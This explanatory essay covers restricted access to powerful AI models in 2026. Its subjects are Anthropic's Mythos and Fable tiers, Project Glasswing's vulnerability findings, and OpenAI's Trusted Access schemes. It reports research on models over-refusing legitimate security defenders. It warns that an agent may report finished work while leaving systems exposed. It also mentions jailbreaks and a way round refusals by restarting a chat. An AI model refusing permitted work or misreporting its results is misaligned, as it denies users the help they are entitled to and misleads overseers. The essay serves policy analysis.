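# Restricting access to powerful AI: safety gains and the costs to individual capability and resilience

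## How access to AI models is restricted, and what is at stake

Restricting access to an AI model means limiting who can use it, or what they can use it for, to prevent harm. Most people don't have their own copy of a powerful model. They send requests over the internet to a provider, a company such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which runs the model on its computers and sets the terms of use. The provider can therefore turn away a customer, block a question or switch the model off, and a government with authority over the provider can order it to do so.

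Such limits exist because many of these models' strengths are dual-use, meaning they can serve legitimate work or help cause serious harm. A model that finds software flaws can help an owner repair them or a thief break in. The same is true in biology. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its newest model outperformed systems built specifically for work on proteins at predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Doctors use this virus to deliver gene therapies, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

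Anthropic sells that model under two names. Mythos, which is available to vetted users, has fewer safeguards (measures against harmful use, such as filters and monitoring) than Fable, which is available to the public. Many of the disputes of 2026 concern Mythos and Fable.

### Where a limit can fall

A developer can decline to release a model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview, an early version. The company did not plan to offer it to the public because the model surpassed all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws.

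A developer can also release a model only to some people. Since October 2026, security professionals have been able to apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers and blocks fewer of its members' requests. Schemes like this, which give vetted people or organisations a model with fewer safeguards than the public gets, are called trusted access.

Some limits apply to particular requests rather than particular people. Fable 5, the first public version, came with classifiers, smaller automated systems that check requests and answers for risk. When a classifier flagged a question about biology or computer security, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic tells users when this fallback happens.

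Location and citizenship are cruder criteria. On 12 June 2026 the US government used an export control (a legal limit on supplying technology to foreign countries or nationals) to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including the company's foreign employees.

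Developers also choose whether to let people download a model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published those of DeepSeek v3, but OpenAI did not publish those of GPT-4. This choice determines whether the other restrictions can be enforced, because once someone has the weights on their own machine, the developer cannot filter requests, check the user's identity or take the model back.

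### Two ways to be wrong

All these limits rely on visible signs of danger, such as an employer's name, a passport or the wording of a question. But the danger depends on the user's intention, which nobody can see. An engineer and a burglar may use identical words to ask a model to find the flaw in a piece of code. So a restriction can let harm through or block legitimate use. A harmless request that a safeguard blocks is called a false positive.

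A provider that lets fewer harmful requests through will usually block more harmless ones, and vice versa. Suppose a classifier assigns each request a probability *p* of being harmful, blocking a harmless request does harm *b*, and letting a harmful one through does harm *h*. Blocking does less expected harm when *p* × *h* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *b*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *b* / (*b* + *h*). If the two errors are equally bad, the provider should block any request that is more likely harmful than not. If letting a harmful request through is ten thousand times worse than blocking a harmless one, the provider should block any request with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, and nearly all the requests it blocks near that threshold will be harmless.

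Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks despite knowing they are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. The margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier launch. Later in June, the company added a classifier against a newly reported jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The classifier stopped the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

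Both errors can fall together only if the classifier gets better at telling the two kinds of request apart. Anthropic has made some progress, though it is hard to say how much. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1, the September version, would intervene 85% less often on medical and biology questions, and that some users would see roughly 60% fewer security interventions per session. These figures measure how often the safeguards intervene, but don't show how many harmful requests now get through. A looser threshold would produce the same drop as a more accurate classifier.

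The value of *h* should include only the harm that the model would have added, because that is all a restriction can prevent. If an attacker has a substitute, such as a rival's model or a stolen copy, blocking the request inconveniences the defender without stopping the attacker. Both errors get worse when the sign of danger is cruder. For example, a rule based on citizenship shuts out a hospital's security engineer in Hamburg and admits a criminal in Ohio.

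### What individuals lose

The most obvious harm is lost capability, and some users lose far more than others. Anthropic reported at launch that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions, on average, triggered the safeguards. But the company had also set the model to pass most biology and chemistry requests to an Opus model, so biologists would have been switched constantly, even though users such as tax accountants would rarely have been affected. One of Anthropic's own tests suggests how much capability the biologists lost. In blinded comparisons, its scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time.

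Dependence on a provider affects even people whose requests all go through. They must accept whatever the provider later decides about price, the model's behaviour and permitted use, and the provider has its own interests. Fable 5's classifiers also screen for distillation, the use of one model's answers to train another. Anthropic says that copies could spread abilities close to those of the most capable models without safeguards, but the rule also protects Anthropic from competitors. Users were angrier that Anthropic had limited Fable's help with machine-learning research without telling them. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who called the limit "shockingly hostile". Anthropic soon began to notify users.

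Monitoring also reduces privacy. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all business traffic on models of this class for 30 days to detect attacks spread across many requests. It promised not to train on the data and to log every time an employee viewed it. Those promises may not satisfy a law firm or clinic with a duty to leave no client records with outsiders. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which describes the current version, 30-day retention is still the default, but eligible customers can now use the model with no retention until a system is ready to run the monitoring on data in the customer's own infrastructure.

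Access can also be withdrawn suddenly. The government's letter of 12 June reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. People can plan around terms that change slowly, but a cut-off without notice leaves them no time to do so, and it is worst for those who had reorganised their work around the model. How well they cope depends on their resilience, meaning their ability to withstand the loss and recover from it.

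People who run a downloaded model on private hardware avoid much of this. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) lists more privacy, stable access and a version that never changes among the benefits of local hosting. It also lists the risk that malicious users can avoid monitoring in the same way.

### The case for restriction and the case against it

The most general argument for restriction starts from harms that nobody can undo. In his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Nuclear weapons were grey because they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom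 asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough to make one. Secrecy would have failed sooner or later, since other physicists would have discovered the method, and a few people would have used it.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology continues to develop, it will at some point yield capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from acting illegally, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts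 over a decade. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Societies mostly let people act and punish those who cause harm afterwards, which works as long as the damage is limited and the survivors can learn from it. Where one misuse of AI could kill millions, prevention has to come first, and providers are conveniently placed to do this because they control access to their models. Bostrom proposes something very similar for biology, where a few closely monitored providers could sell DNA synthesis as a service instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine.

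This argument fits some harms better than others. *Project Glasswing* puts the global cost of cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year. That is under half a per cent of world output, far below Bostrom's threshold, and owners can usually patch a flaw after an attack. An engineered pathogen fits the argument much better. The economist Robin Hanson doubts the broader premise. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, he wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. He also warned that "bad cases make bad law", meaning that reasoning from very unlikely extremes may produce poor policy. His warning carries some weight against broad filters, but less against a narrow filter on weapons work, which hinders few legitimate users.

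The case against restricting access to frontier models rests on how widely useful they are. They can write software, analyse contracts and design proteins, so whoever decides who may use them partly decides who can compete, discover things and argue on equal terms, while keeping full use of the models. Restricting plutonium gives governments much less hold over daily life, because hardly anyone has an everyday use for it. This power would matter even if gatekeepers acted in good faith, and the gatekeepers are companies with rivals and governments with opponents. Anthropic was not the only company affected in June 2026. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also mentions a request that OpenAI limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but it objected that this power belongs in a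 transparent statutory process, which the June order did not follow.

Bostrom's remedy adds to the worry, because a general ability to stabilise a vulnerable world would require far more policing and global governance than exists today. Yet unrestricted release also distributes power, including to people who hold hospitals to ransom. The disagreement is largely about how likely a given capability is to cause a catastrophe and whether the restriction really keeps it from the few who would misuse it.

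### From staged release to usable access

AI developers first faced this argument in public over GPT-2, a model that could write fluent paragraphs but is weak by today's standards. When OpenAI announced it in February 2019, the company published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce deceptive text. It then released larger versions in stages. By the time it released the full model that November, other researchers had published a replica, and OpenAI said it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

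Under staged release, everyone can eventually obtain the model. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) described an alternative in which the developer keeps the model and lets people use it without giving them a copy. To allow safe uses while preventing dangerous ones, the developer has to restrict what users do and stop them from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering the system. Both are easier when the model runs in the cloud. The filters and vetting schemes of 2026 are forms of structured access.

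*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access to AI models: fully closed, gradual or staged access, hosted access, access through the cloud or a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. Solaiman proposed these levels to replace the common practice of calling models simply open or closed, and saw a tension across the whole range between concentrating power and mitigating risk.

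Two years later, Solaiman and colleagues revised this account in *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (2025), arguing that a model can be available without being usable. They considered what a model costs to run, how much technical skill it requires, and whether it meets users' needs, including language. Anyone could download the largest Llama 3.1 model, but running it took at least eight specialised processors at about $25,000 each, or about $200,000 before the cost of servers. ChatGPT's weights were secret, but anyone who could type could use it. Its users included an attacker who, the paper reports, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck on 1 January 2025 after working through the plan with ChatGPT. Price also restricts access. Mythos Preview cost its chosen users $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) once their free credits ran out, while Fable 5.2 costs the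 public $8 for the same amount.

Anthropic's two model lines went through most of these forms of access within eight months:

- **7 April 2026:** Anthropic announces Mythos Preview, withholds it from the public and gives it to selected organisations.
- **9 June 2026:** Fable 5 goes on general sale, and vetted partners get Mythos 5.
- **12 June to 1 July 2026:** The US order leads Anthropic to switch both models off; some US organisations regain Mythos 5 after government approval on 26 June, and Fable 5 returns worldwide on 1 July.
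- **1 September 2026:** Fable 5.1 replaces Fable 5 for the public, while Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) confines Mythos 5.1 to trusted access.
- **9 November 2026 to now:** Fable 5.2 is open to all users, and under Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) organisations in security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2.

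## Project Glasswing: a model given only to chosen organisations

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April, gave the model to chosen organisations instead of the public. It started with eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model only for security work.

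Anthropic restricted access to the model because it was worried about hacking. Its *System Card* (2026), a document on the model's abilities and risks, says that the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules on severe risks, did not require this decision. Anthropic also judged that the risk of a catastrophe from chemical or biological weapons would stay low even if everyone could use the model.

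### What the tests found

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider crash it, steal from it or take it over, and an exploit is code that does so. Mythos Preview was better than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, at both finding vulnerabilities and building exploits, but it improved far more at building exploits. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that it scored 83.1% on CyberGym, a benchmark made from real software flaws, against 66.6% for Opus 4.6. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which both models tried to turn flaws that Mozilla had already patched in its Firefox browser into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

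The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and used a prompt of about a paragraph to ask the model to find a vulnerability. Each copy of the model started from a different file, and the files that the model had ranked as most likely to contain a flaw went first. A final copy checked whether each reported bug was real and important. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings.

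One of the flaws had been in OpenBSD for 27 years without human reviewers noticing it. Computers exchanging data tell each other which stretches have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. Its code never checked where a reported stretch began. An attacker could give a starting point so far away that the arithmetic overflowed and the code treated the same number as both too low and too high. OpenBSD would then delete the only gap on its list, try to attach a new gap to the deleted one, and crash.

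The most worrying test results concerned expertise, which has always limited how many people can do such work. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model overnight for a way to run code on someone else's machine and had a complete exploit by morning. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they were most concerned by the model's ability to combine partial exploits into a whole attack.

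All of this came from the company that sells the model, but the British government's AI Security Institute also ran its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles. No model had solved any at that level before April 2025. The institute also tested it on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, about 20 hours' work for a person. Mythos Preview was the first model to capture the network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed on a simulated industrial control system. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports a retest in May, in which a newer version captured the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial system in 3 of 10.

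The simulated networks had no human defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that someone had already given it access to. That is a narrower danger than the launch publicity suggested, though many clinics and town halls run such networks. Anthropic also discussed the model's abilities with US officials.

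### The argument for a head start

Anthropic's case for choosing the first users has four steps:

1. Other developers will soon have models with the same skills, and some may release them without safeguards.
2. Defenders who get such a model earlier can find the flaws in important software before attackers do.
3. They can repair those flaws, and users can install the repairs.
4. When the capability does spread, attackers will find less to exploit.

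Carlini and colleagues supported the long-run version of this claim with the precedent of fuzzers, tools that bombard a program with random input until it breaks. When security researchers first ran fuzzers on a large scale, people feared that attackers would gain. Attackers did use them, but fuzzers are now a standard part of defence. Carlini and colleagues expected language models to follow the same course eventually, after a rough period.

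The prediction that rivals would catch up was well founded, because Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically to hack. Its hacking skill came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, which every large developer is pursuing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) predicted that many competitors would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

Defenders found flaws quickly. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical in severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

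### Patching as the bottleneck

Repair went much more slowly, at least in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the open-source flaws that its models find. On 2 November they stood as follows:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models produced | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
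| Candidates that those firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Findings that maintainers received | 5,087 |
| Findings that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Findings that maintainers patched | 629 |

Maintainers had thus patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. In May, they had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported, or 14%. The two figures cover different ranges of severity, but there is no sign in them that repair was catching up with discovery. There was also a backlog at Anthropic, which lacked the staff to report many of the flaws that reviewers had confirmed. Of the 5,087 reports that did go out, 3,225 had not been independently checked, so the recipients were left to check them.

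In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security researcher Patrick Garrity compared the 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger with all 37,966 findings, and called the result "a staggering failure". The comparison is unfair because most of the 37,966 are guesses that nobody has examined, and maintainers can't patch flaws they haven't been told about. The ledger had also more than doubled since early September, so many maintainers may still have been within the customary 90 days for producing a fix. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, accepted part of Garrity's criticism and pointed out that the public count omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly patch in their own products.

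Those private repairs may be the programme's main achievement, but outsiders have little way to measure them. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) objected in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to take its data on trust. The company's answer is to publish a digital fingerprint of each finding now and the details later, so that anyone can check that the two match. The fingerprint proves that Anthropic had written up a finding by a certain date, but readers cannot learn whether the flaw was real or serious until the details appear.

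The quality of the reports is also disputed. Reviewers confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they examined, but Anthropic includes in that figure bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainer doesn't intend to fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, had a much worse experience with unreviewed reports. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) says that he received 45 and had analysed 34 by early November. Nineteen weren't vulnerabilities, and he confirmed six as low in severity. Results from one heavily inspected project can't establish the general rate, but they show how much work a volunteer does to find each real flaw when nobody has filtered the reports.

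Anthropic has acknowledged the problem since May, when some maintainers asked it to slow down. They took two weeks on average to patch a serious bug. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) said the company was still limited by the number of people who could check findings. Others had already tried to organise the work. SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026) describes Athena, a coalition of two dozen companies that merges duplicate reports and prepares fixes. By late June it had developed more than 2,000 patches across 500 projects.

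Anthropic reported that customers used Claude Security, its scanning tool for businesses, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after its launch. The tool ran on Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. Anthropic explained that these firms were fixing their own code, so they didn't have to go through volunteers or disclosure rules. The flaws may have been less severe than those Mythos Preview found. Even so, the ability to find flaws, which Glasswing restricted, was not the main obstacle for most defenders.

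Even after a flaw is patched, users remain exposed until they install the fix. An attacker can study a public fix to learn what was wrong, then target users who haven't updated. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could turn known but not yet widely patched flaws into exploits. CyberScoop cites a joint report in which three security organisations warned that attackers using AI were likely to overwhelm organisations in the near term.

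### How long the lead lasted

A head start helps only if defenders can repair their systems before attackers get the same ability elsewhere. By that measure, Glasswing's head start was short. Fable 5, a stronger model, went on public sale on 9 June, nine weeks after Glasswing was announced. A maintainer who learned of a flaw on the day of the announcement still had almost four weeks left of the usual 90 days to fix it. A week before Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards good enough for a general release.

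Fable 5's filters extended Glasswing's restriction by keeping security work away from the strong model, so the chosen organisations kept their advantage in hacking for as long as the filters held. But Anthropic could not control how quickly rivals caught up. By mid-May, five weeks after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was capturing the simulated company network in its best attempts, according to the British institute's results in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. However, OpenAI also gave that model only to users it had vetted.

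There is little evidence on whether the head start prevented attacks. Garrity traced 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. He took this as a sign that the company had exaggerated the danger, but a successful head start would produce the same figure, because defenders would have fixed the flaws before anyone exploited them. The number of findings marked as duplicates in Anthropic's ledger is more informative. It rose from 2 to 1,670 between 8 September and 2 November, though some of that increase may be overdue bookkeeping, as Anthropic updates the ledger in batches. If the rest reflects other people finding the same bugs, the flaws were worth fixing, and keeping them secret gave less protection every month.

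The argument also depends on people outside the programme being unable to use the restricted model. Press reports of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview cast doubt on this. An intruder may not use the model for an attack, and Anthropic could cut off their access because it still held the weights. But the reports weaken any claim that vetting an organisation is enough to know who is using the model. Knowing this became harder as Glasswing grew, because every new member brought more staff, contractors and accounts. Anthropic required the organisations that joined in June to meet its security standards before they got access. In August it went further and began to offer a scanning service in which customers receive a list of flaws and suggested patches from Mythos 5 but can't instruct the model themselves.

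### Who was left out

The first members were mostly technology companies. In June, Anthropic conceded that it had poorly represented power, water, healthcare and communications, and it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some from those sectors. Analytics Insight's *Anthropic Scales Global Cybersecurity Push With Project Glasswing Expansion* named Samsung, NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency as reported members. Most hospitals and foreign utilities had no direct access for the first two months, and the great majority still had none after the expansion. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

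Access depended on persuading Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying for Mythos Preview, while Anthropic had no timetable for a formal application scheme. From the spring, individual researchers and small security firms could apply for looser safeguards on Anthropic's weaker models. The three-tier programme through which qualifying professionals could seek access to a Mythos model did not open until 6 October, six months after the launch. Until then, these researchers and small firms were competing with CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two large security vendors that had been partners from the start.

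Glasswing also protected some people outside it. Anyone who uses Firefox benefits from Mozilla's 271 fixes, and Anthropic chose its June members largely because securing them would protect many others. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. But the benefit is limited to shared software, so a safer browser engine doesn't protect a hospital booking system that a local contractor wrote fifteen years ago. An attacker with a comparable model can search that system as easily as any other.

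Anthropic offered money and services to those outside the project. It committed up to $100 million in credits to Glasswing's members and other participants, and donated $4 million to open-source bodies: $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Credits pay for use of Anthropic's model, whereas donations can pay a person to read reports and write patches. By that measure, the company put up to 25 times as much into finding vulnerabilities, which was already outpacing repairs, although members can also use the model to draft repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced another $35 million in August for groups that help maintainers. This funding was also in credits, but patching was now an explicit aim.

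Since October, open-source projects have also been able to sign up for free scans. The conditions in Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* favour established projects with many users and usually exclude new ones. Anthropic says the service suits teams that can already keep up with reports of serious flaws. Lone volunteers with a backlog are therefore the least able to use the service, although the $4 million was partly meant to help them.

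### Whether the limit was justified

In April there was a good case for some limit on access. No earlier model had given untrained people working exploits overnight, British government testers confirmed much of its strength within weeks, and Anthropic had no filters that it trusted. An immediate open release would have given the same tool to attackers and to maintainers who already couldn't keep up with the reports they had. Most of the problems with patching would have developed faster. The restriction was also temporary in practice, unlike a permanent licence for large firms.

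The objection about who decided is harder to answer. A private company chose which banks, vendors and countries would see their weaknesses first. It set the criteria, heard the appeals and published the results while also selling the product. Delay would have done harm too, and in April no public body was ready to choose instead. But that is a better excuse for how the first fifty organisations were chosen than for six months without an open way to apply. It also doesn't explain why so little of the early money went to the people who write the patches, when Carlini and colleagues had reported on launch day that over 99% of the flaws they had found were still unpatched.

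Anthropic suggested at the launch that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually take over this kind of work. By August, Anthropic was choosing new Glasswing members with the US government, but outside organisations had no say in who was admitted.

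## OpenAI's Trusted Access: proving identity to get more capability

In February 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which let security workers apply for looser safeguards by proving who they were. Defenders needed it because AI models often refused to answer questions that resembled an attacker's. Two months later, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, choosing which organisations could use its strongest model.

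### Why models refuse defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale et al., 2026) measured the problem using 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests came from defenders, so any refusal was a false positive. The models refused 12.2% of requests overall, but none about reading logs. Refusal rates were highest for some of the most urgent work, at 43.8% for system hardening (closing off ways into a machine) and 34.3% for malware analysis.

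The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained terms like "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. But they responded to more than particular words. Campbell and colleagues first tried to predict refusals from attack-related terms and claims of authorisation alone, and scored 0.572 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. They scored 0.827 when they used a numerical representation of each request's overall meaning. The models had apparently learned to avoid anything close in meaning to an attack, which includes a lot of ordinary defensive work.

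The models more often refused students who said they were authorised. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition or the student's place on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of the others. To check whether students had mentioned their role mainly when asking for something risky, the researchers removed the claims and sent the same tasks again. Refusals fell to 13.7%, so most of the gap came from the claims themselves.

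A typed claim such as "I'm on the blue team" is poor evidence because anyone can write it, and attackers do. If attackers and defenders make the claim equally often, the provider learns nothing from it about the chance that a request is harmful, and if attackers make it more often, it counts against the user. The provider needs evidence that an attacker would struggle to produce. Suppose that one in 1,000 people who send a certain request is an attacker, and that the provider will answer only if the chance of an attacker is at most about one in 10,000. A check that lets every defender through would have to stop about nine in ten attackers for the provider to answer everyone who passed.

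Campbell and colleagues tested three models, all from 2024, and found that refusal rates varied widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%. The researchers counted vague answers as refusals too. Their figures are good evidence of how refusals arise, but a poor guide to how often current models refuse.

*Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 150 questions from a public security forum. Three experts had sorted the questions into benign, ambiguous and high-risk. The models answered nearly all the benign questions and 75.3% of the ambiguous ones. When the researchers inserted a fake earlier refusal into the conversation, the models answered only 57.8% of the ambiguous questions, so a defender who has been refused may do better to start a new chat.

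Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model* reports an internal OpenAI test in which the standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of advanced security requests, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for vetted users, completed 95%. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), the requests included chaining several exploits together and getting past login checks, and many defenders still faced high refusal rates in August. Few users send such requests, but professional security testers send them all the time. So current models seem to handle everyday security questions well, and refusals now fall mostly on specialists.

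Refusals may do more damage as defenders hand work to AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. A person who gets a refusal can rephrase the question or do the job by hand, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent may report that it has finished while leaving a system exposed. The agent's standing instructions will probably also say it has permission to do security work, and such claims made the 2024 models refuse more.

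### From a pilot to two tiers

OpenAI admitted in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that restrictions had made good-faith work harder, because defenders and attackers can send the same request. Its models would now refuse fewer dual-use requests from individuals who passed an automated identity check. OpenAI also invited a small number of organisations to use more permissive models.

On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI added higher tiers and a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it had trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled programs without their source code, a skill that malware researchers need. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) set out a target of expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The company wanted to use "clear, objective criteria" and automated checks so that its staff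 would not decide arbitrarily who got access. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* quotes Fouad Matin, a researcher at the company: "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers". Even so, OpenAI first gave GPT-5.4-Cyber only to vetted vendors, organisations and researchers.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) includes an example of what vetting changed. The task concerned a known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites:

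- **Standard GPT-5.5** refused to write a working exploit and offered safer help, such as a tool for spotting vulnerable versions.
- **GPT-5.5 with trusted access** wrote the exploit, along with a vulnerable server to try it on, but declined to run it against a live address.
- **GPT-5.5-Cyber** built a tool for attacking live targets and broke into a test server with it.

OpenAI said that GPT-5.5-Cyber was not meant to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5, and that it had mainly trained the model to be more permissive. By November, that was no longer true of the newest version, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes as a major leap in security research. So people without access to it now miss out on greater ability as well as fewer refusals.

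In August, with OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the company reorganised the scheme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. OpenAI currently divides access as follows:

| Access | Who can have it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any user of the models | Code review, patching and general defence, with normal safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and older models, for work such as malware analysis and testing patches |
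| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest general models, and use of GPT-5.6 Cyber for advanced work such as authorised break-ins |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations with a further approval | OpenAI's newest security model |

This arrangement gives individuals less access than they had before. In May, individual members still used OpenAI's most permissive models, and OpenAI was setting account-security rules for them. Individuals can now apply only for Blue, though a few have Red as an exception. Blue members face the same safeguards as the public on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, the newest general models. In *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, Shao (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber went first to a small number of approved customers because of fears that it could supercharge attacks. OpenAI now picks customers for its strongest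 security model much as Anthropic did in April.

### Stricter checks for biology

OpenAI has a separate scheme for biologists, which is open to organisations but not individuals. Under *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, the applicant must prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to act for an organisation, and the research must fit that organisation's mission. The organisation must vouch for its own controls on staff, including ways to report misconduct, regular reviews of who has access and a named person who watches for insider threats. It must also tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse. An organisation that meets these requirements can use the general models for biology work, but it must apply separately for GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's most capable biology model.

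There are good reasons to ask more of biologists than of security researchers. The worst misuse of biology would be far more destructive than most computer break-ins, and laboratory work usually takes place in institutions, whereas many security researchers work alone. The rule still shuts out some legitimate users, such as a retired virologist or a self-taught programmer who studies public genome data.

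Anthropic runs similar programmes and distinguishes between individuals and organisations in almost the same way as OpenAI. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026), a study of academic access to AI, reports that Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program is for eligible life-science organisations. Its Cyber Verification Program also admits individuals. Organisations that use Anthropic's API or Enterprise plan can apply for any of the programme's three tiers. Anthropic says independent researchers, volunteer maintainers and people who hunt bugs for rewards can apply only for the Defense access tier.

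### Three applicants

Suppose a hospital worries that its booking system has a serious flaw. It authorises three people to try to break in: a salaried engineer at a security firm, a researcher who works alone and a student in another country. All three are honest and equally skilled, and want help from OpenAI's models.

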